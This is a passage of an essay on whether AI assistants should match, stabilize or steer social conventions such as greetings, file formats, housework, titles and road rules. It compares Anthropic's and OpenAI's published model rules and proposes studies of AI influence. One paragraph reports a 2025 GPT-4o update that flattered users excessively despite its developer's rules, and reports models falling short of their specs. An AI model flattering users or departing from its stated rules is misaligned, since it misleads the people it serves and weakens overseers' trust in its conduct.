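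### Greetings and file formats

Following shifting conventions is a good policy for greetings, and an assistant can often do this more precisely than by using the greeting typical of a profession. If it has the recipient's last letter, it can open the reply the same way.

Suppose assistants write a share s of all letters and always match the greeting that the recipient uses. A fraction x of people write "Hi", and matching on "Hi" is worth v times as much as matching on "Dear". Switching to "Hi" then pays when

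v[(1 − s)x + s] > (1 − s)(1 − x) + s

If the greetings are equally good, the threshold is 50 percent at any AI share, including zero. If "Hi" is twice as good, the threshold is 33 percent without AI, 25 percent when the AI share is 20 percent, and 11 percent when it is 40 percent. Matching each recipient therefore makes it easier for people to leave a convention they like less, without requiring the developer to decide which convention is better.

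The drawback of matching each recipient's greeting is that people see their own habits in the letters they receive. If assistants write 40 percent of letters and 80 percent of people have moved to "Hi", a lawyer who still writes "Dear" will see it in 52 percent of incoming letters and may not notice that most colleagues have changed. The method also doesn't work for a first letter to a stranger, where the assistant has to use what people in that profession usually write.

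With file formats, an assistant that handles both can send each recipient the one their software opens, which spares early adopters much of the trouble of switching first. The case for steering is also strongest here. People can test whether a format loses less data, so the developer relies less on its own taste, and a new project has no old files to match. An assistant could suggest the new format for new projects, give its reasons and let the user choose. But a developer that sells software for the new format stands to gain from the switch, so a standards body is a better choice to set a date for everyone to switch. Assistants should keep reading the old format long after that date, because archives will still contain files in it.

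### Housework, titles and roads

An assistant that follows the usual division of housework can make an unequal convention more common. If the woman cooks in 70 percent of couples, an assistant that copied the majority would send every shopping list to the woman. If 30 percent of couples accepted whatever it suggested and the rest carried on as before, the share of couples in which the woman cooks would rise to 79 percent.

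But a couple can change its own arrangement without waiting for other couples to change theirs, which weakens the case for steering. A developer also can't tell whether one partner cooks more because the other does more of something else. The assistant should ask both partners who does what, and if either wants to know, it can report how many hours each has spent on the tasks it tracks. Letting "the user" change the setting isn't enough, because the partner who set up the account may be the one who benefits from the usual pattern.

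An assistant has no neutral policy for a contested form of address. Some people want to be addressed with the gender-neutral title "Mx", while others object to the title on principle. When an assistant drafts a letter for a user, it should by default follow any preference the recipient has stated, since the title refers to that person. If the recipient's preference is unknown, copying the majority supports the majority's side, and keeping to the older titles supports the people who oppose the change. The assistant can use a full name with no title, though some readers will find that odd or cold. If the user insists on a title that the recipient has rejected, the assistant can mention how the recipient is likely to take it, but the user should decide because it's the user's letter.

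On roads, an AI system should stabilize the legal rule until a public authority changes it, as Sweden's did, and follow local custom only where the law doesn't settle the matter. Following each convention as often as people do is the policy that interferes least with greetings, but it would make no sense on roads. If one car in a hundred strayed onto the wrong side by mistake, a fleet that copied that proportion would deliberately send one in a hundred of its own cars there.

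### What would change these answers

The choice of policy hardly matters when the AI share is small. With equally good greetings and an AI share of 2 percent, the threshold is 51 percent under stabilizing and 49 percent under steering. At an AI share of 40 percent, the thresholds are 83 and 17 percent. A small developer can therefore concentrate on pleasing its users, unless other companies' assistants have the same habit, because the relevant share is then the total for all of them.

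Steering a convention is easier to justify when people can easily undo the change. Converting a file to a new format and back may lose nothing, but a couple can't easily recover a career that one partner gave up. Developers may overestimate how reversible their choices are, because they can withdraw an update in a day but can't make people return to the old convention. They might not discover this in a small trial, since a convention changes little until the number of people departing from it reaches a tipping point.

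The agreement of the people a system affects matters more than that of its users. The recipient of a message can't edit its greeting as the sender can, and a pedestrian can't change the settings of someone else's car. The ability to override a default is good protection only when the person who can override it also bears the consequences.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith argue that because Anthropic's model Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. They also want AI to respect people's "epistemic autonomy", their ability to form their own beliefs. These principles count against covert steering. But the honesty principle doesn't apply to an assistant that opens every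 letter with "Dear" out of habit, because nobody is trying to deceive the reader.

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself by default, as many professionals do. Claude can use this default to answer a question about the title "Mx", but not to choose which title to put on an envelope. They deal with custom more indirectly, by asking Claude to meet standards that users expect but don't state. Their highest priority concerning existing institutions is that Claude not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. This protects the people who supervise Claude, but Claude can't use it to decide which customs to preserve.

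OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should follow relevant social norms by default under the new version. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. Models should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

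The new Spec also contains a strong argument against steering. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Under that passage, a model may help users reconsider, for example before they send an angry email, but leaves the decision to them. The same approach would suit the user who insists on a title the recipient has rejected.

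Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left the "red line" principles in its Spec unchanged. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale. It also limited how far local custom can change ChatGPT. Unless the law requires more, adapting ChatGPT to a place or person may override only "guidelines", the Spec's weakest defaults.

None of these rules settles whose norms are relevant when a sender and a recipient differ, or how soon a model should adopt a new convention. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, emphasizes good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, which would include most conventions. But every copy of a model is likely to judge much the same way. Rules against persuasion don't solve this problem either. OpenAI (2024) already told models in the first draft of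 the Spec not to try to change anyone's mind, but people can pick up a model's wording without anyone trying to persuade them.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. It cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of what the documents describe.

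### Who decides

Users already decide many small matters of convention. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. User choice is a good rule for greetings, but it can leave people stuck with a worse convention. It is also limited, because under the Spec, instructions from the company that builds an app outrank users' instructions. OpenAI expects competition to discourage companies from restricting users too much, but competition does little for recipients, who aren't the customers.

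Developers sometimes decide against a widespread custom. Askell and Carlsmith note that many people see nothing wrong with white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, but ask Claude not to tell any. Anthropic has a good claim to set that rule because it covers what the company's own product sincerely asserts, which people need to be able to trust. A developer has a much weaker claim to decide how its users greet each other. Deciding that for them would also be hard to reconcile with the aim, in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), of AI that more people can help to shape.

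OpenAI reports that it gathered views from more than 1,000 people worldwide, then adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The public's role was therefore advisory, and the company made the final decisions. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank answers according to the Spec, and its rankings mostly agreed with the participants'. But OpenAI had previously trained that model on data about human preferences, which may account for some of the agreement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is continuing the consultation in a looser form by asking people where they disagree with the new Spec.

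A worldwide sample of 1,000 people isn't much use for local conventions, because it would include only about one member of a community that makes up 0.1% of the world's population. To decide how an assistant should begin a lawyer's letter, a developer would do better to survey lawyers and their clients.

Law is the right way to make this choice when a mismatch can injure people who never agreed to use the system. Sweden's switch to driving on the right and the recall of Tesla's rolling-stop function both protected people inside and outside the car. But legislation is too slow and heavy-handed for greetings, and it can backfire, as Senegal's ban on genital cutting may have done in places. Law can also make AI systems behave differently from country to country without users knowing why. In its red lines, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind in ChatGPT.

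### Several systems instead of one

Suppose four systems each write 10 percent of all letters, instead of one system writing 40 percent, and each developer picks "Dear" or "Hi" independently, as if by tossing a coin.

| How the four systems divide | Probability | People who must write "Hi" before others gain by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Two use each greeting | 37.5% | 50% |
| Three use one, one uses the other | 50% | 67% or 33% |
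| All four use the same one | 12.5% | 83% or 17% |

Four independent systems would therefore usually have less effect than one, and their effects would often cancel out. This works only if developers choose independently, which is doubtful because GPT and Claude share favourite words. Developers may also copy each other's rules. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Claude's constitution could influence other AI labs and make its approach normal across the industry.

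Shared guidance is still useful. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance because developers have had little independent advice on writing model specs. Developers could agree on how to disclose and test their defaults without agreeing on the defaults themselves.

Variety is also valuable only where differences are harmless. Four assistants with different greetings give people some choice, but four that save work in incompatible file formats create the mismatches that conventions exist to prevent. Self-driving cars from different companies should all keep to the same side of the road.

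### Measuring the influence of AI

Researchers need to know how many letters an AI system writes, how often users keep its greeting, and how people write without it to find out whether it is changing a convention. Developers could publish the first two figures along with each default and the date it last changed. Anthropic says it publishes the constitution partly so that people can distinguish behaviour it intended from behaviour it didn't, but people can't use a general document to tell whether a greeting was intended if nobody wrote a rule about it. OpenAI made the problem harder when it removed style rules, because a model still has habits when it has no information about the user, and outsiders now have fewer written rules to compare them with.

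Developers can already count what people ask for across many conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. These figures measure how people use Claude but not whether its answers changed anyone's views. Counting greetings in an assistant's drafts would have the same limitation.

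To measure the effect on people, researchers could randomly give half of 200 participating firms an assistant that opens letters with "Hi" and the other half one that opens with "Dear", then compare how employees open their own letters several months later. They would have to randomize whole firms because colleagues influence each other. If the share of letters opening with "Hi" had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, a study of this size could reliably detect an effect of about eight points. Recruiting more firms would help much more than collecting more letters from the same firms.

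The researchers could then switch the assistants' greetings off and keep counting the greetings employees use. If employees kept the greeting they had picked up, the assistant would have changed the firm's convention and not just its letters. The experiment would itself slightly steer the firms' conventions, so the firms would need to know that their greetings might change, and they would need to be free to withdraw.
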